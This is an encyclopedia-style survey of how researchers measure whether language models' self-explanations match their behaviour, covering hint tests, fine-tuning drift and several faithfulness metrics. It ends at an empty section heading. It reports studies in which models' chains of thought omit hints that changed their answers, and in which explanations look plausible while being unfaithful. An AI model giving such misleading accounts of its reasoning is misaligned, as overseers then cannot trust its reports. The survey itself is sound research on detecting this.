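# Self-explanation agreement in fine-tuned language models and how training affects it

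## What is compared when a model explains itself

A self-explanation is a large language model's own statement of what influenced its answer, or of how the answer would change if someone edited the input. Self-explanations usually sound sensible, whether or not they are true. If a model says that part of the input influenced its answer, an experimenter can check this by deleting that part, running the model again and seeing whether the answer changes.

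Suppose a multiple-choice question with options A to D ends with the words "Hint: A". The model answers A with the hint and B without it. The hint changed the answer, so an explanation is true if it credits the hint and false if it credits only the merits of option A. Researchers call the part they delete, here the hint, a cue.

Training a model to explain itself better also changes its ordinary answers. An explanation can therefore be scored against the model as it was before this training or as it is afterward. The two scores can differ, because the explanation may be true of only one version of the model.

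### Faithfulness and plausibility

The vocabulary comes from work on interpreting neural networks that predates today's chatbots. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separated two qualities that researchers had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's answer. In the running example, "I chose A because it fits the definition best" may be plausible, but it is unfaithful because the model stops choosing A when the hint is removed. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation.

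Two of their guidelines matter for everything below. The first is that people should not grade faithfulness by reading explanations, because they would be grading plausibility instead. The second is that scoring should ignore whether the model's answer is correct, because a model can explain a wrong answer faithfully. In the running example, the explanation can be true whether or not B is the right answer.

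The definitions have hardly changed since. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same ones. They are hard to apply because nobody can look up a model's true reasoning and compare it with the explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers therefore rely on proxies, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. The proxy here is behaviour with and without the cue. It is precise, but it treats two models that give the same answers as having the same true explanation, however differently they arrive at them.

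Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that deletion tests suit language models at all. Deleting words can leave an unnatural text that causes odd behaviour, and a model may answer from memory whatever the text contains. These are serious problems for an explanation that lists the important words of an input and leaves the reader to infer what deleting them would do. They matter less for the statement "without the hint I would answer B", because running the model again without the hint shows whether that prediction is correct, whatever the reason for the answer. The objection does limit how far the result generalises, since the test covers only one edit to one input.

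### The hint test

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the test to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 planted biasing features in prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models' answers followed these features, but their chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it answers, did not mention them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues added six types of hint to questions from two standard collections and tested two models trained to reason at length, both now old. When a hint had changed the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young applied the same six types to 12 models with downloadable weights and found acknowledgment rates between 39.7% and 89.9%.

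*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) sets out the procedure formally. The experimenter runs the model on the plain question and records its answer, then picks one of the other options at random and adds a hint pointing to it before the question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". The model answers again, and the experimenter keeps only the cases in which it switches to the hinted option. A second language model then reads each chain of thought from these cases and judges whether it mentions the hint. The score is the share of these chains that mention it.

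A failure on this test can be interpreted in more than one way. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an incomplete explanation, which omits something that influenced the answer, from an unsound one, which cites something that did not. The hint test detects only omissions, since it discards every question on which the hint had no effect. Zaman and Srivastava argue that an omission does not necessarily make an explanation unfaithful, because any short text about a large computation leaves things out, and the hint may be one of them.

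Asking the model directly about the hint avoids much of this dispute. A model asked "what would happen without the hint?" cannot leave out the hint for lack of space. Its reply can also be wrong either by denying an influence that exists or by reporting one that does not. But the experimenter has chosen which cue to ask about, so a correct reply does not show that the model would have mentioned it unprompted.

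### Building the label and asking for it

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, built a large set of such questions with known answers. They took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, added a hint naming a random option, and ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, with and without the hint. A fixed template then turned each pair of answers into a sentence, the explanation label, without human judgement. If the answers differ, the label is that the output would change to the model's answer without the hint. If they are the same, the label is that the output would remain unchanged from that answer.

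| Answer with the hint | Answer without it | Explanation label |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | would change to B |
| C | B | would change to B |
| B | B | would remain unchanged from B |
| A | A | would remain unchanged from A |

The top row is the running example. Li and colleagues ask for the explanation by giving the model the question with its hint still attached and adding, "If the hint were removed how would the assistant answer change?" The model replies with one of the two template sentences, filling in a letter. To get the sentence right, it has to work out what it would answer without the hint and whether that differs from its answer with the hint. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of question and points out that its models do this without writing a chain of thought first.

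The idea behind the label appeared earlier in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), which proposed judging an explanation by how well it lets a reader predict the model's output on other inputs. The paper calls this property counterfactual simulatability. The hint question is close to the simplest possible case, because there is only one other input (the same question minus a few words) and the explanation is itself the prediction.

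If a model always followed the hint, or never did, almost every label would be the same and there would be nothing to learn. Li and colleagues therefore adapted the hint's wording to each model. They wrote "The answer is B" for Qwen3-8B, and for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B they wrote that B was the answer to "the previous, unrelated question".

### Training, and why it leaves two sets of labels

Without training, small models explain themselves poorly. In Li and colleagues' test, Qwen3-8B produced the exact label 8.9% of the time before training and 83.4% after.

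Supervised fine-tuning trains an existing model further on pairs of prompts and desired replies. It adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its computation) to make the desired replies more probable. Here the prompt is the question about the hint, and the desired reply is the label.

This training reduces cross-entropy. For a single reply, cross-entropy is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the desired text, which is about 0.69 when the probability is 0.5, 0.11 when it is 0.9, and 0 when it is 1.

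KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero when the two are identical. One way to do behavioural regularisation is to add a KL penalty to the training objective, which keeps the model's ordinary answers close to those of the original model.

Fine-tuning with LoRA adapters takes fewer computing resources than updating all of a model's weights. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a pair of thin matrices for each chosen weight matrix, adding their product to it. The rank is the width of the thin matrices. For a square weight matrix with 4,096 rows, rank 32 means training about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

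In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own replies, a rule scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, so no desired reply is needed. For example, *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) rewards a chain of thought when a second model that reads it can predict what the first would answer on an altered input.

Guo and colleagues combine two of these in a single objective. They write $M_0$ for the base model, meaning the model before explanation training, and minimise

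$$\text{cross-entropy on the explanation labels of } M_0 \;+\; \lambda \cdot \text{KL divergence from the ordinary answers of } M_0 ,$$

where the number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the regularisation. At $\lambda = 0$ the model trains on explanations alone.

In the basic set-up, the labels come from the base model before training and are not updated as the model changes. Because the model uses the same weights to explain and to answer, training that improves its explanations can also shift its answers to ordinary questions, including questions with hints. Researchers call this shift behavioural drift. The KL penalty reduces it but does not remove it.

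Suppose that after training, the model in the running example no longer follows the hint and answers B with or without it. Its training label was "would change to B", but a label built from its current behaviour would be "would remain unchanged from B". If the model is asked about the hint and replies that its answer would remain unchanged from B, it contradicts its training label but describes its current behaviour correctly. If it replies that its answer would change to B, it matches a training label that is no longer accurate.

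Guo and colleagues use two scores. Self is the share of a model's explanations that match labels built from its own current behaviour, and Orig is the share that match labels built from the base model's behaviour. The two scores are equal before training. They call it introspective coupling when a trained model's Self is higher than its Orig, and they report that this can occur even though the training labels all come from the base model.

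Many studies compute only one of the two scores. Li and colleagues keep the model that supplies the labels fixed while they train the model that explains, so their 83.4% is an Orig score. They acknowledge in a footnote that this is not self-explanation in the strictest sense, and argue that explaining the pretrained model is more useful. That aim is reasonable, but a high Orig score alone does not show whether the trained model is describing its own current behaviour or the pretrained model's.

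### The scores

Write $x$ for the question with its cue $C$, $x_{\setminus C}$ for the same question without it, and $y_M(x)$ for the answer of model $M$. The explanation label is a pair, the changed-or-unchanged part and the letter:

$$e_M(x) = \big(\mathbf{1}[y_M(x) \neq y_M(x_{\setminus C})],\; y_M(x_{\setminus C})\big)$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 if it does not. With $\hat e_M(x)$ for the explanation that the model actually gives, explanation match over $N$ test questions is

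$$\mathrm{EM}(M \to M') = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \mathbf{1}[\hat e_M(x) = e_{M'}(x)]$$

Self is $\mathrm{EM}(M \to M)$ and Orig is $\mathrm{EM}(M \to M_0)$. The explanations are the same in both. Only the labels differ.

Explanation match requires both parts of the sentence to be right, and researchers usually report the parts separately as well. Content match is the share of explanations with the right letter. If the label is "would change to B", then "would remain unchanged from B" has the right letter but is wrong about whether the answer changes. The explanation "would change to C" correctly predicts a change but gives the wrong letter.

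For the changed-or-unchanged part the usual measure is F1, which combines two questions: how many of the explanations that predict a change are right, and how many of the real changes the explanations catch. With $TP$ for changes that the model correctly predicts, $FP$ for changes it predicts that do not happen and $FN$ for changes it misses,

$$\mathrm{F1}_{\text{changed}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

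Unchanged F1 is the same calculation with the roles swapped. Guo and colleagues report the two F1 scores separately, while Li and colleagues average them. For the trained Qwen3-8B, Li and colleagues report an averaged F1 of 87.0% and a content match of 90.6%. Both are higher than the 83.4% for the whole sentence, as expected when either part can be wrong independently.

Behavioural match leaves explanations aside. It compares the ordinary answers of two models, and counts a question only if the models agree on both versions of it:

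$$\mathrm{BM}(M, M_0) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \mathbf{1}[y_M(x) = y_{M_0}(x)] \cdot \mathbf{1}[y_M(x_{\setminus C}) = y_{M_0}(x_{\setminus C})]$$

Behavioural match can differ from the share of questions on which the two models have the same explanation label. In the top two rows of the table, one model answers A with the hint and the other answers C, but both answer B without it. Both labels are "would change to B", because a label records only whether the answer changes and what it is without the hint. The question still counts against behavioural match because the models give different answers with the hint.

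With four options, there are 16 possible pairs of answers but only eight possible labels, because each "would change to" label covers three pairs. Two models that behave alike always share a label, but models that behave differently can share one too, so behavioural match can be lower than label agreement but never higher. The two measures are equal in tasks with only two possible answers, such as refusing or complying with a request, because the label then determines both answers.

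### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, researchers test a model after explanation training on 1,000 questions it has not seen. They build one set of labels from the base model and another from the trained model, and the two sets agree on 800 questions. The trained model's explanation matches the shared label on 720 of those 800. On the 200 questions where the labels differ, its explanation matches the trained model's label 130 times, the base model's label 40 times and neither 30 times.

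| | Questions | Matches own label | Matches base label | Matches neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels agree | 800 | 720 | 720 | 80 |
| Labels differ | 200 | 130 | 40 | 30 |
| All | 1,000 | 850 | 760 | 110 |

Self is 85% and Orig is 76%. On the 800 questions where the labels agree, an explanation that matches one label also matches the other, so these questions add the same amount to both scores. The nine-point gap comes entirely from the other 200 questions, which add 130 matches to Self and 40 to Orig, a difference of 90 out of 1,000.

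The gap therefore depends on both how often the labels differ and how the model's explanations split when they do. If training had changed only 50 labels, with the same split, the gap would have been only 2.25 points, even though the model would have been just as inclined to describe itself. Comparing gaps between experiments can mislead if we don't also consider how many labels training changed in each.

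Researchers also report the share of disagreements in which the explanation matches the model itself rather than its predecessor. Over all 200 questions, this share is 130 out of 200, or 65%. Leaving out the 30 explanations that matched neither label makes it 130 out of 170, or 76%. If such explanations are excluded, 50% is an even split, but if they are included, a model could score 45% and still match itself more often than its predecessor. Guo and colleagues report shares of 79%, 82% and 63% on three tasks but do not spell out which denominator they used, so it is safer to compare these figures with one another than with figures from other studies.

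The labels agree on 80% of questions, so this invented model's behavioural match can be at most 80%. If the two models gave different hinted answers on 30 of the 800 questions where the labels agree, behavioural match would fall to 77%, but Self and Orig would not change.

### Baselines

An explanation match of 85% sounds high. How much it means depends on what a model could score without knowing anything about itself.

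A model can score well by always giving the most common reply. In Li and colleagues' test set for Qwen3-8B, removing the hint changed the answer on 929 questions and left it unchanged on 466. A model that always predicted a change would be right about whether the answer changed 67% of the time. Its changed F1 would be 80%, which looks skilled, but its unchanged F1 would be zero, so it helps to see the two scores separately. In their test set for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the other hint, unchanged answers are the majority, with 877 unchanged and 518 changed. Hase and Potts face a similar imbalance. The cues in their training set flipped the answers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 35% of the time on average, so a monitor that never reported a cue's influence would be right in 65% of cases. They instead report G-mean, the square root of the product of the share of real influences that the monitor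 catches and the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly clears. A monitor that always gives the same verdict has a G-mean of zero.

If one reply is common enough, it undermines the training as well as the score. Guo and colleagues had this problem because their base model refused nearly every adversarial prompt whatever the cue, so nearly every label for those prompts was "unchanged". A model trained on such labels can learn to repeat that word without learning anything about itself.

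Random guessing among the eight possible labels would be right 12.5% of the time. In the older hint test, some answers change for reasons unrelated to the hint, and with four options a random switch will land on the hinted one a third of the time. The model would then be marked down for not mentioning a hint that had no effect. Luo and colleagues divide their score by a factor that accounts for these chance matches, a correction they take from Chen and colleagues. *CRoS* (2026), a paper on training for faithful reasoning, instead uses open-ended questions, where a random switch is much less likely to land on the hinted answer.

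Testing a model before training shows how much of the score the training added. Li and colleagues found that untrained Qwen3-8B scored 8.9%, below the 12.5% for blind guessing, so the model was making systematic mistakes. Guo and colleagues gave their untrained model a few examples in the prompt and got between 14% and 18% on their three tasks. Both results make it hard to argue that a model of this size already had the skill and only needed the right question. They don't show what the model learned from training. It may have learned to read off its own behaviour, or a good set of rules about which questions and hints go with which labels.

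Testing the second possibility requires a baseline that uses only the input and no information from the model. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels that researchers had derived from the models' internal activations. Simple classifiers given only the input predicted the labels as well as the models did. When Singh and colleagues broke the link between the labels and the meaning of the input, the models' accuracy fell to near the majority-class level.

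The hint task has an obvious shortcut of this kind. Guo and colleagues measured the base Qwen3-8B at 73% correct on MMLU. A reader who knew the exam answers but nothing about Qwen could therefore predict the model's answer when it isn't misled on roughly 73% of the questions, by assuming that it answers correctly. A content match of 90.6% is still good compared with 73%, though less striking than when compared with the untrained model's 35.3%. A stricter control is to train a different model on the same labels and see how well it does.

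The last baseline concerns the labels. Language models often sample their words at random from computed probabilities, and Herrewijnen and colleagues warn against treating a single run as definitive because the same model can give different outputs to the same input. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes a hint as shifting the distribution of a model's answers, and studies its effect by sampling many times.

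The noise can be large. In another invented example, a model answers A with the hint 90% of the time and B otherwise. Without the hint, it answers B 80% of the time and C otherwise. If the model is run twice on both versions, its behavioural match with itself on this question is only 56%. Its most common label, "would change to B", comes up in 72% of runs, so even an explainer with complete knowledge of the model could not expect to do better than 72% here. Li and colleagues always take the most probable answer, which removes nearly all of this noise but treats a 51% preference and a 99% preference alike. Guo and colleagues define their labels as samples, so a measured drift of, say, 20% has to be compared with the disagreement between two runs of the base model, which may account for much of it.

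This kind of noise favours neither score. If training had left every answer probability unchanged, the base label and the model's own label would be two draws from the same distribution, and an explanation would match each equally often on average. Sampling can therefore dilute a real difference between Self and Orig, or produce a small one by luck in a single test set. Guo and colleagues check for luck with McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that count towards one score but not the other. In the worked example, those questions split 130 to 40, which would practically never happen with fair coin flips.

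## Measurements on models that were not trained to explain themselves

For a model without explanation training, Self and Orig are equal. Researchers have measured how well the explanations of released models agree with their behaviour, and the results depend heavily on the method. Some ask the model to suggest an edit and then test it. Others check whether its explanation mentions a decisive word, compare the inputs that influenced its answer with those that influenced its explanation, or test whether the explanation helps a second model predict the first model's behaviour.

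### Edits that the model proposes

In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) asked models for explanations that they could check by running the model again. In one example, Llama 2 70B answers no when asked whether a candidate is a good fit for a senior software job. When asked to edit the résumé, in five words or less, so that the answer would be yes, it changes the degree from biology to computer science. The researchers then submit the edited résumé in a new session, since the earlier request could itself lead the model to answer yes. If the model now answers yes, the edit counts as faithful.

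In the redaction version of this self-consistency check, the model blanks out the words it needed for its answer, or lists them for the researchers to blank out. The explanation passes if the model can no longer classify the redacted text and answers "unknown".

Madsen and colleagues ran these checks on five models from 2023 and found no reliable pattern. On film reviews, Llama 2's explanations were most faithful when given as edits, Mistral 7B's when given as lists of words, and Falcon 40B's when given as redactions. Llama 2 70B's edits were faithful on film reviews but not on the other three tasks. They conclude that people should not trust self-explanations in general.

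Passing doesn't prove much self-knowledge either. A model could pass the redaction check by blanking out the whole text, though Madsen and colleagues did not see this happen. Changing "dull" to "gripping" in a film review would flip almost any competent classifier's answer, so a model can pass the editing check by knowing about film reviews rather than about itself. Madsen and colleagues accept that a model could pass by imitating people well enough at both classifying and editing.

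In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families to edit texts so that their own answers would change. On film reviews, with the simplest prompt, the share of edits that flipped the model's answer rose from 3% for the 1B Llama to 82% for the 70B one, and from 17% to 94% between the smallest and largest Qwen. Across all settings, the flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at locating the evidence behind their own predictions. But larger models are also better at the task and at following instructions, and the flip rate cannot be used to separate these explanations. The study did not test whether one model's edits flip another model's answers just as often, which would help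 distinguish them.

The same study compared prompts. One of them asked the model to list the words behind its answer and then to change only those. Its effect on Qwen 2.5 72B, on film reviews, was to make the edits look better while they worked less often:

| | Plain prompt | List the words first |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that flip the model's answer | 94.0% | 82.9% |
| Closeness to the original text (0 to 1) | 0.780 | 0.887 |
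| Share of edits on words that human annotators marked as evidence | 54.3% | 59.8% |

Kalyvas and colleagues write in their discussion that this prompt lowers faithfulness, but their full results are mixed. The flip rate was lower than with the plain prompt in 9 of 20 settings, including all six with Qwen models of 14B or more, but the average over all 20 was slightly higher (63% against 62%). In their abstract, they make the weaker claim that the prompt does not consistently improve faithfulness. Still, the results for the larger Qwen models show that explanations can move closer to what people expect while becoming less faithful to the model.

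### Mentions of a decisive word

Most explanations that people read are ordinary prose, which can't be applied directly as an edit to the input. An older method, the counterfactual test, inserts a word into the input. If the answer changes and the new explanation does not mention the word, the explanation is unfaithful. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *The Probabilities Also Matter* that a model could get a perfect score by repeating its entire input as its explanation. To be informative, an explanation has to mention influential words more often than irrelevant ones.

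Their replacement, the correlational counterfactual test (CCT), has four steps:

1. Run the model on an input and record the probability of each possible answer.
2. Insert a random adjective or adverb, run the model again, and add up the absolute changes in these probabilities. Half of that sum is the word's impact, $I$.
3. Set $E$ to 1 if the new explanation contains the inserted word and to 0 if it does not.
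4. Repeat for many insertions and compute the correlation

$$\frac{\sum_i (E_i-\bar E)(I_i-\bar I)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (E_i-\bar E)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (I_i-\bar I)^2}}$$

where the bars denote averages. In one of their examples, the model has to say whether a sentence about four horses pulling a carriage implies that the horses are scrawny. Inserting "joyous" before "horses" shifts 0.7 of the probability between answers, and the new explanation says that joyous horses are not scrawny. That insertion has high impact and a mention, which raises the correlation.

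The two tests can rank explanations in opposite orders. On a set of commonsense questions, Llama 2 70B's explanations left out 24% of the words that had changed its answer, the lowest share on any of the three tasks. The correlation was also the lowest of the three, at 0.083, because the explanations repeated much of the question whether or not those words mattered. On pairs of sentences like the one about the horses, the explanations left out 29% of the decisive words, but the correlation was 0.411.

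*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) introduced the phi version of the CCT (phi-CCT). It uses the same formula but sets $I$ to 1 if the model's top answer changed and to 0 otherwise, so it also works for models whose probabilities are unavailable. Across the paper's experiments, phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variance in the original CCT, compared with 9% for the older counterfactual test.

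With two yes-or-no variables, the correlation simplifies to

$$\phi = (h - f)\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m(1-m)}}$$

Here $h$ and $f$ are the shares of decisive and harmless words that the explanations mention, $p$ is the share of insertions that change the answer, and $m$ is the share of explanations that mention the inserted word. Suppose a model's explanations mention 80% of decisive words and 20% of harmless ones. If half of the insertions change its answer, $\phi$ is 0.60. If only 1.4% do, the rate the 2025 paper found for Qwen 2.5 72B on one task, $\phi$ falls to 0.17, even though $h$ and $f$ are unchanged.

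A low score can therefore mean that the inserted words rarely mattered. This makes it hard to interpret the near-zero phi scores that *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah and Siegel, 2026) reports for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B before training. When the words rarely matter, short explanations also score better, because false mentions lower the score more than missed ones. In the 2025 paper, Siegel and colleagues avoid both problems by asking for explanations of five different lengths, plotting $h$ against $f$ for each, and taking the area under the resulting curve, which is 0.5 for an uninformative explainer.

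In a test of 75 models, faithfulness scores rose with accuracy on the task and, within each model family, with size. The researchers suggest that on commonsense tasks, a competent model can give a faithful explanation without any insight into its own workings, because the reason that sounds most natural to people is often the one that leads to the right answer.

Both versions of the test insert single adjectives and adverbs and search for them by matching text, so an explanation that calls "joyous" irrelevant still counts as mentioning it. If a sentence already contains a sufficient reason for the answer, adding another changes little, so the second reason counts as unimportant in the test. A mention is also less informative than the answer to the hint question, because an explanation can mention the word without stating what the model would have answered without it.

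### Inputs behind the answer and the explanation

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, measure which parts of a question the model uses, without rewriting the question. Their measure, CC-SHAP, uses Shapley values, which divide an output among the inputs according to how much each contributed. To get a word's value, they hide it along with various subsets of the other words, then average how much adding it back changes the probability of the model's output.

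They do this for the answer and for each word of the explanation. They divide each set of values by the sum of its absolute sizes, so that long and short outputs are comparable, and average over the words of the output. This leaves two lists of contributions, $a$ for the answer and $e$ for the explanation, with one number per input word. The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists,

$$\text{CC-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_j a_j e_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j e_j^2}}$$

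which is 1 if the model draws on the inputs in the same proportions both times. On most of their tasks, Llama 2 and Mistral scored slightly below zero before chat training and slightly above it afterward. For explanations given after the answer on the sentence pairs, Mistral 7B went from −0.08 to 0.18.

CC-SHAP does not check whether the explanation is true. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that similar contributions are a necessary condition for faithfulness, but this is doubtful for some explanations. In the running example, the model answers A mainly because of the hint. To say correctly that it would answer B without the hint, it has to work from the rest of the question. Suppose the hint and the question contribute 0.8 and 0.2 to the answer, but 0.3 and 0.7 to this true explanation. The true explanation would then score 0.61, while a false one with contributions of 0.7 and 0.3 would score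 0.99.

### Help in predicting the model

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, build on counterfactual simulatability by measuring how much an explanation improves predictions of the model's answers. They give a model a short profile, for example of a patient who may have heart disease, and record its answer and explanation. They then pick another profile that usually differs in one or two features. A second model, the predictor, sees the first answer and guesses what the first model will say about the new profile, once without the explanation and once with it. With $A_0$ for the predictor's accuracy without explanations and $A_1$ for its accuracy with them, the normalised simulatability gain is

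$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

The measure is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanations produce. For Google's Gemma 3 4B, explanations raised accuracy from 70.4% to 81.2%, which is 10.8 of a possible 29.6 points, or 36.5%.

The study covers 18 models, 7,000 pairs of inputs from seven datasets, and five predictors. Gemma 3 4B had the highest gain and Qwen3 0.6B had the lowest, at 11.0%. In the Qwen3 family, the gain rose with each increase in model size, reaching 35.6% at 32B. In the Gemma 3 family, it rose sharply between 1B and 4B and then levelled off. The proprietary models, all since superseded, showed no clear trend. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 33.8%, while the more capable Claude Opus 4.5 reached only 28.4%.

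The explanations did not always improve predictions. The mean gain was 42.8% on diabetes diagnoses but 6.0% on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit. On the dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B's gain was −30.4%, so its explanations made the predictions worse. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let the car drive on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve and kill the men. Between about 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

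The positive result is robust, but it's less clear how much of the gain comes from self-knowledge. Without an explanation, the predictors wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of the cases where the model's answer stayed the same. Explanations reduced this to between 12% and 20%, so part of the gain comes from correcting the predictors' bias. The two strongest predictors gained only about 5 points from explanations, while the other three gained 11 or 12.

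Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points of NSG. Mayne and colleagues interpret this as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model has information about itself that an outsider lacks. The advantage is small, however. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes, so most of the benefit came from reasons that another model could supply. The substitute explainers were also a weak baseline, because they had not been trained on the models they replaced.

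### Why the scores do not line up

Parcalabescu and Frank ran eight existing tests on the same models and questions. On the sentence pairs, Llama 2 7B appeared faithful 1% of the time in a version of the hint test and 65% of the time in the counterfactual test. The model answered only 23% of these questions correctly, below the 33% expected from guessing, so the tests were measuring the consistency of a model that could not do the task. GPT-2, an even weaker model, hardly reacted to changes in its input. Not reacting counts as a pass on the hint test, where it scored 100%, but as a failure on the test that cuts its reasoning short, where it scored 0%.

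The scales differ as well, and so does the score of an explanation that contains nothing specific to the model.

| Measure | Possible scores | Score of an uninformative explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction check | 0% to 100% | 100% if it blanks out everything |
| Editing check | 0% to 100% | High if the edit would change anyone's answer |
| CCT and phi-CCT | −1 to 1 | 0 on average |
| CC-SHAP | −1 to 1 | No fixed value |
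| NSG | Up to 100%, with no fixed minimum | About 0, but 28% to 33% for another model's explanation of the same answer |

A flip rate of 40%, a correlation of 0.4 and an NSG of 40% do not represent the same amount of faithfulness, and no formula converts one into another. Comparing models on a single measure with the same inputs is safer. Even the effect of model size depends on the measure. Kalyvas and colleagues and the 2025 paper by Siegel and colleagues found that larger models did better, Parcalabescu and Frank found no trend, and Mayne and colleagues found one only in some model families. Mayne and colleagues suggest that size stops mattering once a model is moderately capable. This fits their data but not the results of the editing check, where the flip rate often kept rising with model size up to 70B parameters.

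Parcalabescu and Frank make the more basic objection that all such tests, including their own, measure self-consistency and not faithfulness, because a model's answers and explanations could agree even if they came from unrelated internal processes. This is a strong objection to claims about how a model reasons. It is weaker against claims about what the model would answer if the input changed, because those claims assert only agreement with behaviour.

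### Ordinary fine-tuning

Developers fine-tune models to follow instructions, please users or solve problems, usually without any data about the model's own behaviour. Several studies have compared faithfulness before and after such training. They score each version only against its own behaviour, not its predecessor's, so they provide something like a Self score for each version but no Orig score.

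Instruction tuning has no consistent effect. In Parcalabescu and Frank's comparison, chat models were generally more self-consistent than their base versions, although CC-SHAP showed no clear difference for the Falcon models. The 2025 paper by Siegel and colleagues compared 34 pairs of pretrained and instruction-tuned models and found that the tuned models did better on commonsense questions and the pretrained ones on sentence pairs. Explanation length may account for much of this difference, because longer explanations mention more words of every kind. The pretrained models imitated human explanations, which were longer than the tuned models' own on the commonsense questions and shorter on the sentence pairs.

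Mayne and colleagues tracked NSG through the training of Olmo 3, a model family whose developers published checkpoints from each stage. NSG stayed flat or fell during pretraining and generally rose during the later stages, reaching 34.3% after the last round of reinforcement learning on the 32B reasoning model. One stage of ordinary supervised fine-tuning lowered NSG while turning the reasoning model into one that answers directly.

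*RFEval* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for Olmo 3 7B and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B. Supervised fine-tuning left faithfulness about the same or slightly improved it, while adding reinforcement learning reduced it from about 60% to 46% in one family and from 61% to 51% in the other. The two studies measure different things. *RFEval* tampers with the model's reasoning, then checks whether the model's stance stays consistent and whether the reasoning influences its answer. Because this kind of reinforcement learning mainly rewards correct final answers, it could teach a model to recover from bad reasoning. That would lower its *RFEval* score without making its explanations less useful for predicting its answers.

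In *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on medical, commonsense and mathematical questions. To measure faithfulness, they cut the models' reasoning short, paraphrased it or replaced part of it with filler, and checked whether the final answer changed. Faithfulness fell on average after fine-tuning, mostly in the smallest model. But except in mathematics, the training data contained answers without reasoning, and a model that has learned to answer directly will naturally depend less on the steps it writes first. This is a real change in behaviour, but it does not show that the model has become worse at saying what influenced it.

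## Training on the base model's explanations, with and without regularisation

Guo and colleagues trained models on explanations and computed both Self and Orig, which the studies of ordinary fine-tuning did not do. Their results show which version of the model the explanations fit better. Their main model was Qwen3-8B, and they updated all of its weights. Most training runs took less than eight hours on one or two GPUs.

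### The training objective

The training data have two parts. One consists of questions about a cue, $q$, each paired with an explanation label $e$ from the base model. The other consists of ordinary inputs $x$, with and without the cue, and the base model's answers $y$. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(M) = \mathbb{E}_{(q,e)}\big[-\log p_M(e \mid q)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{M_0}(y \mid x)\,\|\,p_M(y \mid x)\big)\big]$$

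where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the data. The KL term compares the two models' answer probabilities on each ordinary input:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_y p_{M_0}(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{p_{M_0}(y \mid x)}{p_M(y \mid x)}$$

This penalty depends heavily on the base model's confidence. Suppose the base model gives B a probability of 90% and C 10%, and training moves the model to 45% and 55%, so its answer changes from B to C. The penalty is 0.45. If the base model gives B only 55% and C 45%, and training reverses those figures, the penalty is 0.02. The penalty for changing an answer is therefore small when the base model gave both options similar probabilities, and most of the changes that still occur under regularisation are probably of this kind.

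This objective does not reward a high Self score. Even when training has changed the model's answer to a question, the cross-entropy term still pushes the explanation toward the base model's label. A model that minimised both terms perfectly would answer exactly like the base model and reproduce its labels, so Self would equal Orig. The two scores can differ only because training is imperfect. Some ordinary answers change despite the penalty, and some explanations don't match the base model's labels on new questions. Self exceeds Orig when these two kinds of error tend to go in the same direction.

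### Three tasks

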